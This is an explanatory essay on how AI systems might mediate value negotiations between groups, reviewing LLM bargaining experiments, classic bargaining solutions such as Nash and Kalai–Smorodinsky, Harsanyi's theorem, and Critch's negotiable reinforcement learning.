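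In one of the games, two players divide three books, a hat and two balls. In the researchers' example, the trained model values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Before training, the two models told each other their priorities but kept repeating calculations and confusing whose items were whose, and the conversation ended after 11 turns without a deal. After training, the model asked what its partner wanted and proposed to keep the books and one ball. The partner accepted, and each side got 8 points, for the highest possible total of 16.

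The researchers compared 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training. After training, the model logrolled, or traded one kind of item for another, in 80.3 percent of conversations, up from 72.3. It used what its partner had told it in 91.3 percent, up from 82.7, but revealed its own values in 57.0 percent, down from 71.3. Rewarding one side's payoff therefore taught the model to logroll more often but also to reveal its own priorities less often. Two models trained this way might find fewer trades with each other than either would with an untrained partner.

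The gains varied by game. The researchers scored the games so that 1 means getting half of the highest possible payoff immediately. In the game with books and hats, the model's score on new examples rose from 0.52 to 0.70. In a game about dividing camping supplies, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, while a rival training method reached 0.54. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved from 0.12 to 0.38 with the books and hats, but hardly at all with the camping supplies.

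Models can miss a good agreement even when every payoff is public. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, each told to do the best it could for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and a plan needed all three votes to pass. If it failed, the groups got a fallback, which in one game was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second voted against it, and everyone got the fallback.

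In 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the group at risk of losing always asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone, but such a plan passed in only six. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing at random among the four available plans would have put a mutually beneficial one to the vote about half the time, so the extra information only brought the model up to chance level. The voters were not at fault, since they approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the threatened group vetoed every plan that would have hurt it.

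Majority rule produced more agreements than unanimity, but worse ones. In 24 rounds of conflict among representatives played by GPT-4.1, a majority approved 15 plans, and each left one group with fewer points. When plans needed unanimous support, only two passed, and both helped everyone. The veto protected the weakest group but did not help anyone find the better plan. If the rules had let the threatened group put its own request to a vote, a plan that benefited everyone would have reached the ballot in all 60 games with Qwen.

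### Advisers, delegates and newer models

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI assistant helps people gain from negotiating. The study put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips that each person valued differently. Earlier groups without help had achieved about 54 percent of the maximum gain, partly because people made cautious offers and favoured one-for-one swaps. Each new group played three games with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It acted as an adviser that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on a player's plan in another, and a delegate that made the move itself in another. Players could ignore it on any turn.

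When asked which kind of help they would choose again, 44 percent of participants picked the adviser and 19 percent picked the delegate. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total, by about 8 percent of the maximum. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for testing three kinds of help, so the result is suggestive at best. The evidence is also weaker because the comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

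Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the advice. In the games with an adviser, accepted trades that began with the model's help produced an average joint gain of 3.2, compared with 2.7 for trades that people devised alone. People often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to their usual offers. They had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took about 10 seconds of that to answer, which made it harder to use the advice well.

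A delegate that nobody can overrule would be hard to accept in a negotiation over values, because much of the case for trade depends on consent. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people veto a delegate's decisions before they take effect. A and B could let their delegates search freely for packages but keep the final vote themselves, which is close to what Yang and Nyarko's participants did.

Stronger models bargain better on some measures. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. In each, a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. Before accounting for delay, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0 percent of the possible gain and the strongest group achieved 98.9 percent. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money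 for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

How the gains were split depended on which company made the model. When both sides used models from the same company, buyers received 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. If A and B brought delegates from different companies, part of the result could reflect that choice rather than what their members care about.

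*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports much lower success on a different set of 160 tasks. Agreements were nearly efficient 21.2 percent of the time for a Claude model and 14.5 percent for GPT-5.4. They were both efficient and reasonably equal only about 8 percent of the time. The two papers measure success differently. An agreement that secures 90 percent of the possible gain adds to Liang and Xu's average but counts as a failure in *From Chats to Markets*. Liang and Xu also gave their models the formulas for calculating payoffs.

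None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment was an old model even when they ran it, and Jiang and colleagues chose very small ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do, though Liang and Xu's comparison suggests that newer models will capture more of the available gains. Better models will not necessarily divide those gains more fairly.

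Ordinary software may still be the better tool for part of the work. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models against purpose-built programs in a tournament of freight price negotiations. The language models lost to the two best programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Those models were fairly small, and a negotiation over price alone leaves no room for logrolling. But if A and B have honestly stated their weights, a simple program can find the best packages exactly. A language model is more useful earlier, for finding out what people want and which issues they have overlooked.

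### From two groups to millions of people

Adding parties can quickly shrink the gains from trade. Suppose a third group, C, assigns 60 points to animal protection, where it sides with B, and 20 points each to heritage and local autonomy, where it sides with A. C gets 50 points from meeting halfway but none from the trade that gives A 70 and B 80, so it would veto that trade. Some packages benefit all three groups. The best one that treats them equally gives A its way on heritage, goes 54 percent of A's way on animal protection and 16 percent of A's way on local autonomy. Each group then scores about 51, one point more than from meeting halfway.

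More issues make room for more parties. Write *d* for how far a package moves each issue from the halfway point towards A's side. A gains if

70*d*₁ + 10*d*₂ + 20*d*₃ > 0,

and every other party has a similar condition, with minus signs where it opposes A. If there are at least as many issues as parties, some package will almost always benefit everyone. Requiring each party to gain the same small amount gives one equation per party, and there are enough unknowns to solve them all. The exceptions are coincidences, such as two parties that want opposite things with identical weights.

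When there are more parties than issues, there may be no package that benefits everyone. In 1962 the mathematician J. G. Wendel proved a theorem that gives the odds of finding one if each party's weights are random and independent, and every set of views is as likely as its exact opposite. The chance that *n* parties can all gain from a package covering *m* issues is then the chance of getting fewer than *m* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For ten parties and three issues, it is 9 percent. With a thousand issues, ten parties can always find a package that benefits them all, but a million people with a veto each have practically no chance. Real opinions cluster, which improves the odds, but the calculation is a strong reason to let a small number of groups bargain for their members.

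Unanimous consent also gets harder for ordinary reasons, such as misunderstanding or distrust. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 139 of 150 people accepted the proposal. If ten parties each accepted independently with that probability, all ten would accept 47 percent of the time. With 100 parties, all would accept about once in 2,000 attempts. A mediator would need several rounds of proposals, or a rule that lets an agreement go ahead over a few objections.

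An organiser can measure the priorities of millions of people by interviewing a sample. If members' weights on an issue typically differ from the group's average by 20 points, interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen members will usually give that average to within about one point. Covering thousands of issues is harder. Someone who divides 100 points among 1,000 issues has a tenth of a point for each on average, and nobody has settled views at that level of detail. The organiser would have to ask about broad issues first and then ask different people about the details.

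The value of one issue may also depend on how the parties settle another. B might care less about protecting heritage through the AI system if local communities could do it themselves. With 1,000 issues, almost 500,000 pairs could interact. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) maps which issues affect one another, and argues that such complex negotiations almost always need a mediator. Its mediator proposes packages and asks further questions until it finds an efficient one, rather than collecting everyone's full preferences at the start, as the organiser of an auction might. This saves effort because many combinations never come up.

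A mediator that has interviewed millions of people about their priorities would hold valuable and sensitive information, which cryptography can partly protect. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) describes a negotiation with three mediators. One proposes agreements, and the other two evaluate them. Each party splits its preferences into two parts that are meaningless on their own and gives one part to each evaluator. For example, A could split its weight of 70 on animal protection into 12 and 58, and B could split its weight of 20 into 63 and −43. The first evaluator adds 12 and 63 to get 75, and the second adds 58 and −43 to get 15. Their results add up to the correct total of 90, though neither evaluator has seen a real weight.

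With only two parties, A could subtract its own 70 from the total to learn B's weight, so the method hides more when many parties take part. It fails if the two evaluators share what they know, because they could then reconstruct everyone's preferences. A and B could reduce that risk by appointing one evaluator each, since neither group would want to help the other learn its priorities.

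## Choosing one agreement among the efficient ones

A mediator who knows the weights of A and B can find every efficient package, but there are infinitely many. With A's score written first, they lie on the straight lines connecting (0, 100), (70, 80), (90, 30) and (100, 0), in that order. If the fallback is 50 points each, both groups would accept any efficient package between about (50, 85.7) and (82, 50). Any move along this stretch helps one group and hurts the other, so the groups need a rule for choosing a point on it. Developers who train a model on several groups' preferences face the same choice, and Cai and colleagues note that the results depend strongly on the choice of rule.

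### Four rules and their answers

Let *a* and *b* be the scores of A and B, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their fallbacks. Let *a*⁺ and *b*⁺ be the most that each could get without pushing the other below its fallback, which here means 82 for A and 85.7 for B. Four rules matter most here:

- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so that (*a* − *a*₀)/(*a*⁺ − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀)/(*b*⁺ − *b*₀), and makes that fraction as large as possible.
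- The equal-gains solution, also called egalitarian, sets *a* − *a*₀ equal to *b* − *b*₀ and makes both as large as possible.
- The utilitarian sum maximizes *a* + *b*.

| Rule | A's points | B's points | Total | A's share of local autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 70 | 80 | 150 | 0% |
| Utilitarian sum | 70 | 80 | 150 | 0% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 72.1 | 74.7 | 146.8 | 11% |
| Equal gains | 72.9 | 72.9 | 145.7 | 14% |

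All four rules give A its way on animal protection and B its way on heritage, so they differ only over local autonomy. At (70, 80) the gains are 20 and 30, and no other package gives a product of gains above 600. From there, B loses 2.5 points for each further point A gains, because B cares more about local autonomy. The equal-gains rule gives both groups 72.9. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A slightly less than that, because B could have gained slightly more than A, and each group gets 69 percent of its largest possible gain.

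The choice of rule changes A's result by about 3 points and B's by about 7. A different fallback can change the results by much more.

### What each rule gives up

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived the product from four axioms. The agreement must be efficient. If the parties' positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. Multiplying one party's points by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the agreement (scale invariance). If some options disappear but the chosen agreement remains available, it must still be chosen (contraction independence).

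Choosing the package with the highest product of gains is the only rule that meets all four conditions, and the example of A and B shows why. Scale invariance lets us measure A's gains in units of 20 points and B's in units of 30. The package worth 70 and 80 then gives each group one unit, and no available package gives them more than two units in total. In a larger, symmetrical set of options that includes every way of sharing two units, efficiency and symmetry would require one unit each. The real options are a smaller set that still contains this result, so contraction independence requires the same choice there. The same steps work for any two parties if we use each party's gain at the highest product as its unit.

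No move away from the Nash solution raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Switching from (70, 80) to equal gains, for instance, would raise A's gain by 14 percent and cut B's by 24 percent.

In Nash's own example, maximizing the product of the gains leads to a different agreement from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and in the solution Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

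Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Suppose that engineers can at first build only three packages that both groups would accept, worth (50, 85.7), (74, 70) and (82, 50), though the groups can also draw lots between them. The Nash solution is (74, 70). The engineers then learn to build all the other packages. Every old option remains, and neither group's best possible score has changed, but the Nash solution moves to (70, 80), so the new options leave A 4 points worse off.

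In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition, under which a party can't lose when new options appear and the other party's best possible score stays the same. Only their rule, which Raiffa had proposed in 1953, satisfies this condition together with Nash's other three. In the engineers' case, the agreement it selects moves from about (70.2, 72.5) to (72.1, 74.7), so both groups benefit.

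The drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that options nobody will choose can affect the result. If the groups rule out packages that give A more than 75 points, the agreement worth 72.1 and 74.7 is still available. But A's largest possible gain has dropped from 32 to 25, and the solution now gives A only 70.4. A would therefore have a reason to oppose ruling out extreme proposals.

The equal-gains rule meets a stronger condition, that new options never hurt anyone, even if they change the best possible scores. Meeting it means giving up scale invariance and sometimes efficiency. Maximizing the sum gives the highest total, but it is neither scale invariant nor monotonic, and it can leave someone worse off than the fallback.

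| Condition, for two parties | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always efficient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treats the parties alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New options hurt no one if the best possible scores stay the same | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No one falls below the fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

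### Counting A's points four times

Suppose someone decides that A's concerns matter four times as much as B's and multiplies all of A's points by four. A's fallback becomes 200 and its highest score 400, but neither group's preferences change. The table shows the results converted back to the original points.

| Rule | A's points counted once (A / B) | A's points counted fourfold (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
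| Nash | 70 / 80 | 70 / 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 72.1 / 74.7 | 72.1 / 74.7 |
| Equal gains | 72.9 / 72.9 | 58.3 / 83.3 |
| Sum | 70 / 80 | 100 / 0 |
| Sum, if neither group may fall below 50 | 70 / 80 | 82 / 50 |

The Nash solution does not change, because multiplying A's gain by four multiplies every product by four and leaves their order the same. Maximizing the sum now gives A everything and leaves B 50 points below its fallback. Kıbrıs mentions the remedy of considering only agreements that everyone would accept, but B then gains nothing over its fallback.

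The equal-gains rule shifts the agreement in the opposite direction. A gain of 8.3 original points now counts as 33.3 for A, which equals B's gain, so A receives no more than that. Judging A's concerns to matter more therefore helps A under one rule and hurts it under another.

These differences come from the information each rule needs. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, with two parties and infinitely many options, a rule that uses only each party's ranking of the options must either let one party dictate or always leave both at the fallback. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also use how strongly each party feels about one option relative to another, which A and B express by dividing 100 points. The sum and equal-gains rules also compare A's gains with B's.

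Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Harsanyi's method is to estimate how another person's upbringing, experience and temperament affect what they get out of a situation. These estimates can be wrong, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi rejects the claim, made by Robbins and others, that they are meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons and uses the idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to help make them.

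Harsanyi admits that some comparisons between people may be impossible. If people say they greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that an observer doesn't enjoy at all, the observer may have no way to tell whether they really do. A's concern for animals seems closer to this case than to the concert ticket. It is a moral conviction, and the happiness of A's members is a poor measure of it.

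A rough comparison may still be good enough. The package worth 70 to A and 80 to B has the highest total as long as one of A's points counts for between 0.29 and 2.5 of B's, so a developer can recommend it without knowing whether the right figure is 0.5 or 2. Above 2.5, A should also get local autonomy, and above 3 it should get everything.

Some theorists doubt that any rule can avoid comparing utility between parties. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives both Harsanyi's weighted sum and the Nash rule as sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit of comparison. For A and B, the Nash solution implies a unit that makes one of A's points worth 1.5 of B's. At that rate, A's gain of 20 equals B's gain of 30, and the Nash rule, the equal-gains rule and the sum rule all select (70, 80). But the rate depends on the available options and the fallback, so it would change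 if they did, and it doesn't measure how much A's members suffer or enjoy.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) states that "any theory of compromise requires interpersonal utility comparisons" and makes them by scoring each option, for each party, by the share of options that party likes less. The compromise is the option whose lower score is highest. Of the eight packages that give each issue entirely to one side, this is again the one worth 70 and 80. A weakness of this scale is that adding several similar packages to the list can change the scores of all the others.

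### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions, which concern how to rank prospects, including lotteries:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects from worse to better follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
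- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, follows the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem says that the overall ranking must then follow the sum of people's utilities, with a suitable scale for each person. By the third assumption, two prospects that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good, so overall value *W* depends only on the list of people's utilities. By the second, a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values. If *u* and *v* are two such lists, this means

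W(½*u* + ½*v*) = ½W(*u*) + ½W(*v*).

This condition, together with the same condition for other odds, makes *W* a weighted sum, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, plus a constant. The third assumption makes every weight positive.

The Nash product violates the second assumption. The packages worth (82, 50) and (50, 85.7) each leave one group with no gain, so both have a product of zero and rank as equally good. A coin toss between them gives the groups expected scores of 66 and about 67.9, with a product of about 286, so it ranks above both packages. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good results can't be better than either.

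Whether this is a mistake depends on what one thinks of fair lotteries. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that giving two people an equal chance can be better than favouring one of them, even if one of them has to lose. Anyone who agrees will reject the second assumption, and therefore the proof. Others reject the third assumption because they think equality matters in itself.

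Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. It is equally compatible with counting A's points once and counting them four times. Greaves accepts this criticism, which means that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's formula through the weights.

A second dispute is about whether the utilities that the theorem adds up measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that they may not, because they come from rankings of risky prospects. Someone who turns down a gamble may get little extra benefit from the larger prize, or may just dislike risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. On this view, the disagreement is largely about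 words.

Harsanyi also asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. A person equally likely to belong to A or B can expect 75 points from the traded package and 72.9 from equal gains, so they would choose the trade. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone in this position would instead make the worst outcome as good as possible. If the groups' scores are comparable, that person would choose equal gains, under which nobody gets less than 72.9.

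### Which compromise people prefer

Most of these arguments rely on theorists' intuitions about a few examples. Moore and colleagues instead generated thousands of cases and asked people to judge some in which the sum and the Nash product select different proposals. Each case had three groups of equal size and three proposals from a local health department. A proposal could shorten waits or journeys, reduce the cost of a visit or add years of life.

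In one case, a proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another proposal saves each of the three groups $51. The first has the higher sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, about 132,700 against 10,200.

The two rules disagreed in 162 (0.8 percent) of the 19,657 cases in the main set, which used only the values 1, 51 and 101. When the researchers drew values at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed in about 17 percent of cases. In three existing collections of value judgments, they disagreed in 1.5 percent of cases or fewer, though the researchers describe these figures as rough.

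The participants were American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test on reading the charts. Each version of the experiment had 102 participants. They chose the "best compromise" using a bar chart showing the sum as an area, a three-dimensional chart showing the product as a volume, both charts, or neither. The table covers the main set of cases in which the rules disagreed.

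| Charts shown | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

People clearly preferred the Nash product, and the preference was strongest among those who saw only the chart designed to represent the sum. But the cases used only the values 1, 51 and 101, so the two rules could disagree only when the sum's choice left at least one group with almost nothing. Many people who rejected that choice may simply dislike extreme inequality.

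Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Participants also preferred the Nash product to a rule that maximizes the smallest benefit. The researchers then compared the Nash product with the sum minus a penalty for inequality. People preferred the Nash product for most sizes of the penalty, but for two moderate sizes the rules made identical choices in the main set of cases, so the results don't show whether people favour the product itself or a sum with a moderate penalty. Participants were also judging as outsiders, and the cases concerned health services rather than moral convictions. The word "compromise" may have led them towards proposals with something for everyone.

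The researchers gave the same cases to language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When the Nash and sum rules selected different proposals, GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal 83 to 93 percent of the time and never chose the sum proposal. When both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 65 percent of the time. These models are now long out of date, so the results are no guide to what current models would choose. Ali's newer experiments, from November 2026, tested whether models reach mutually beneficial agreements, not which of these rules they favour.

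### Need and expensive tastes

Critics of the Nash solution object that it ignores need. Multiplying A's points by four doesn't change which agreement is chosen, even if A's members have four times as much at stake. The solution also tends to favour whoever is less afraid of risk.

Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union that wants to keep a high tariff on European goods. The tariff *t* can be anything from 0 to 1, and failed talks are worth zero to both sides. If the EU's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the Nash solution is a tariff of 0.5. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is √*t*, the tariff falls to 0.33. People with little to fall back on often have good reason to be cautious, so the rule may give them less because they need more.

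But the other rules share this fault to some degree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions set the tariff at 0.38 for the cautious country, and maximizing the sum of utilities sets it at only 0.25. A defender of the Nash solution could also say that its tariff of 0.33 gives the country a utility of 0.58, fairly close to the EU's 0.67, because the country values the first part of the tariff highly.

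One argument for ignoring how much a party claims to have at stake overall is moral. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers two people dividing a pie. Scale invariance means that one person's share doesn't depend on how intensely the other wants pie in general, so nobody can exploit a partner for being easily satisfied. The practical argument, which is behind Hortala-Vallve's proof, is that everyone would claim to have more at stake if that got them a better deal.

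None of this helps a party in need. The parties could protect it by setting a welfare floor, a minimum benefit for every party, or by giving it more weight in the Nash formula. Weights are applied as exponents on the gains, and their effect here is modest. If A's weight is twice B's, the solution moves from (70, 80) to about (71.3, 76.7).

Equal gains has the opposite problem, because a party with little left to gain can hold back everyone else. Suppose a third party already has 97 of its 100 points without an agreement, and can get the other 3 without taking anything from A or B. If all three must gain equally, A and B also gain only 3 points and stop at 53 each. This is inefficient, because both could have much more without hurting anyone. The usual fix is to keep raising the others equally once one party can gain no more, which brings A and B back to 72.9.

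The repair fails when pleasing the difficult party leaves less for others. If B gets only a tenth as much satisfaction from each point as A does, the equal-gains rule gives A about 53.5 points and B 84.7. An egalitarian might accept this if B's members are hard to satisfy because they are ill or oppressed. It is harder to accept if they have merely cultivated demanding standards, and the scores alone don't show which is the case. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids the problem by comparing each party's gain with the most that party could have gained, but it also gives no priority to those who are ill or oppressed.

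### When the parties disagree about the rule

A and B prefer different rules, since A gets most from equal gains and B from the Nash solution or the sum. Both can defend their preference on principle. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that AI systems trained separately on different ideas of fairness may fail to cooperate. If A's delegate insists on 72.9 points and B's on 80, they have no deal and both groups get 50, so A would be risking a gain of 20 points to get 3 more.

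One response is to choose a rule that people are likely to converge on. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers parties that can't communicate and have to guess which agreement the others will aim for. It argues that they are more likely to settle on a solution that economists have already found, especially one with plausible axioms. This narrows the options, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both qualify.

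The economist Eric van Damme proposed a procedure in which each party names a rule and demands what that rule would give it. If the demands conflict, neither party may receive more than it has just demanded, and they apply their rules again to the remaining options. Suppose A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A first demands 72.1 points. That cap lowers A's largest possible gain, so its rule gives it 70.7 in the next round, then 70.3, and eventually 70. B demands 80 throughout. Kıbrıs reports that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium of this game is for both parties to name Nash.

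This is a neat argument for the Nash solution, but the procedure favours rules that satisfy contraction independence, the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. It also doesn't settle every dispute. If group A names the equal-gains rule, A keeps demanding 72.9 however many rounds the groups play, because that rule also satisfies contraction independence.

Rachmilevitch suggests a more cautious approach for parties that see merit in several rules. Each party should get at least the lowest score that any of these rules would give it. If A and B accept all four rules as reasonable, A should get at least 70 points and B at least 72.9. If A complains about a package that meets this standard, B can point to one of the four rules under which A would have done no better. Any efficient package between (70, 80) and (72.9, 72.9) meets the standard, so A and B could choose one by splitting the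 difference or drawing lots.

For two parties, this idea also gives some support to the Nash solution, which always gives each party at least the lower of its scores under the equal-gains and sum rules, if the sum rule is limited to packages that both would accept. Rachmilevitch reports that it is the only scale-invariant rule that does so without sudden jumps when the options change slightly. With three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can always meet this standard. A developer working with many groups would therefore need them to agree on a rule first, preferably before they state their weights, when each would find it harder to work out which rule favours it.

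## Parties who disagree about the facts

So far A and B have disagreed only about values, but people with different values often also disagree about what will happen. If A thinks an event is likely and B thinks it unlikely, each will give up something in the outcome it considers unlikely in return for more in the other. Both can find this deal attractive, although at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

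### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Suppose A and B disagree about whether cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, will outsell farmed meat by 2045. A puts the probability at 0.9 and B at 0.1. The answer won't change how much either group cares about the three issues, and for simplicity we count only how the AI system behaves after that date. The traded package gives A 70 points and B 80 whatever happens. They could instead agree that the system will follow A's preferences entirely if cultivated meat outsells farmed meat, and B's entirely if it doesn't. Each group can then expect 90 points by its own forecast.

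Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what every efficient agreement of this kind has in common. Two parties build a machine that will make a series of observations and decisions on their behalf. Each judges the machine's policy, its plan for what to do after any observations, by its own beliefs about how the world works. If the machine can also choose between policies at random, a policy is efficient only if it maximizes

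*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here *U*₁ is party 1's utility and E₁ is the expected value according to party 1's beliefs.

Each party's expected value is an average over everything the machine might observe, and each possibility counts in proportion to how likely that party thinks it is. Once the machine has made the observations *o*, it can affect only the part of the sum that belongs to *o*. At every step it therefore has to choose the action that maximizes

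*w*₁P₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂ | *o*],

on the assumption that it will choose in the same way later. P₁(*o*) is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's own actions. This recursion has two consequences. The machine must judge each party's benefit by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the machine has seen. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability which that party gave to what actually happened.

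If A and B start with weights of ½ each and cultivated meat wins, A's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Each of A's points then counts nine times as much as one of B's, so A wins even local autonomy, which is worth 20 points to A and 50 to B. If cultivated meat loses, the weights are reversed and B wins everything. The efficient policy for equal starting weights is therefore the bet that each group values at 90 points. If both groups had given the event the same probability, the weights would have stayed equal, and Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum would have been efficient.

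When two parties hold different beliefs, fixed weights can leave both worse off than a bet would. In an example also used in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30 points, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each can expect 27 points, compared with 20 from equal halves. A robot with fixed weights gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, gives Alice the whole cake if it is above two thirds, and halves the cake in between. If her weight is exactly a third or two thirds, the robot could break the tie by colour, but one of them still couldn't expect more than 20 points.

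Desai joined Critch and Russell in 2018 to test such a machine. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a simulated agent crosses a frozen lake towards one of two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every step goes where the agent intends. The other wants goal 2 and believes that one step in five goes astray. When every step succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful step cut the ratio of the second party's weight to the first party's by a fifth. After eight steps, the ratio had fallen to 17 percent of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the first step went astray. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight dropped permanently to zero.

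### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A and B both prefer the bet to the traded package, so by the usual standard the bet is a Pareto improvement. But if they shared a forecast, with any probability *p* that cultivated meat wins, A could expect 100*p* points from the bet and B 100(1 − *p*), for a total of 100 instead of the traded package's 150. A would do better than under the traded package only if *p* were above 0.7, and B only if *p* were below 0.2. They accept the bet because their errors, or at least their disagreement, keep them from seeing this loss.

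The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group hopes the bridge will bring in a flood of foreign goods and sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin holds that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because only the people's reasons could justify building it, and those reasons contradict each other.

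A related theorem applies when people's beliefs and values both differ. Under some technical conditions, an overall ranking that follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous strict preference must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of result to a much wider class of preferences. Critch's machine avoids the problem by acting as if the facts could reveal whose values are correct. Critch calls the variable that links facts to values "merely a fiction" and accepts that many people would consider it a mistake to mix them in this way. For example, A could know more about the meat market without being right about animals.

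Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, try to separate such bets from worthwhile trades. In one example, Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap. In another, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3. The two deals are mathematically identical, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the probability, whereas a difference in tastes involves no error. The Pareto standard already requires everyone involved to prefer the deal given their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues add that there must be some single belief under which they would all prefer it.

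The condition still lets people with different beliefs trade. Agnes gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, puts the chance at 30 percent and would still supply $1 million for half the profit. Agnes's forecast would justify the deal for both of them. No single forecast would justify the bet between A and B for both parties, since *p* can't be both above 0.7 and below 0.2. A reviewer can check whether such a forecast exists using only the parties' scores for each outcome, without finding out what they believe.

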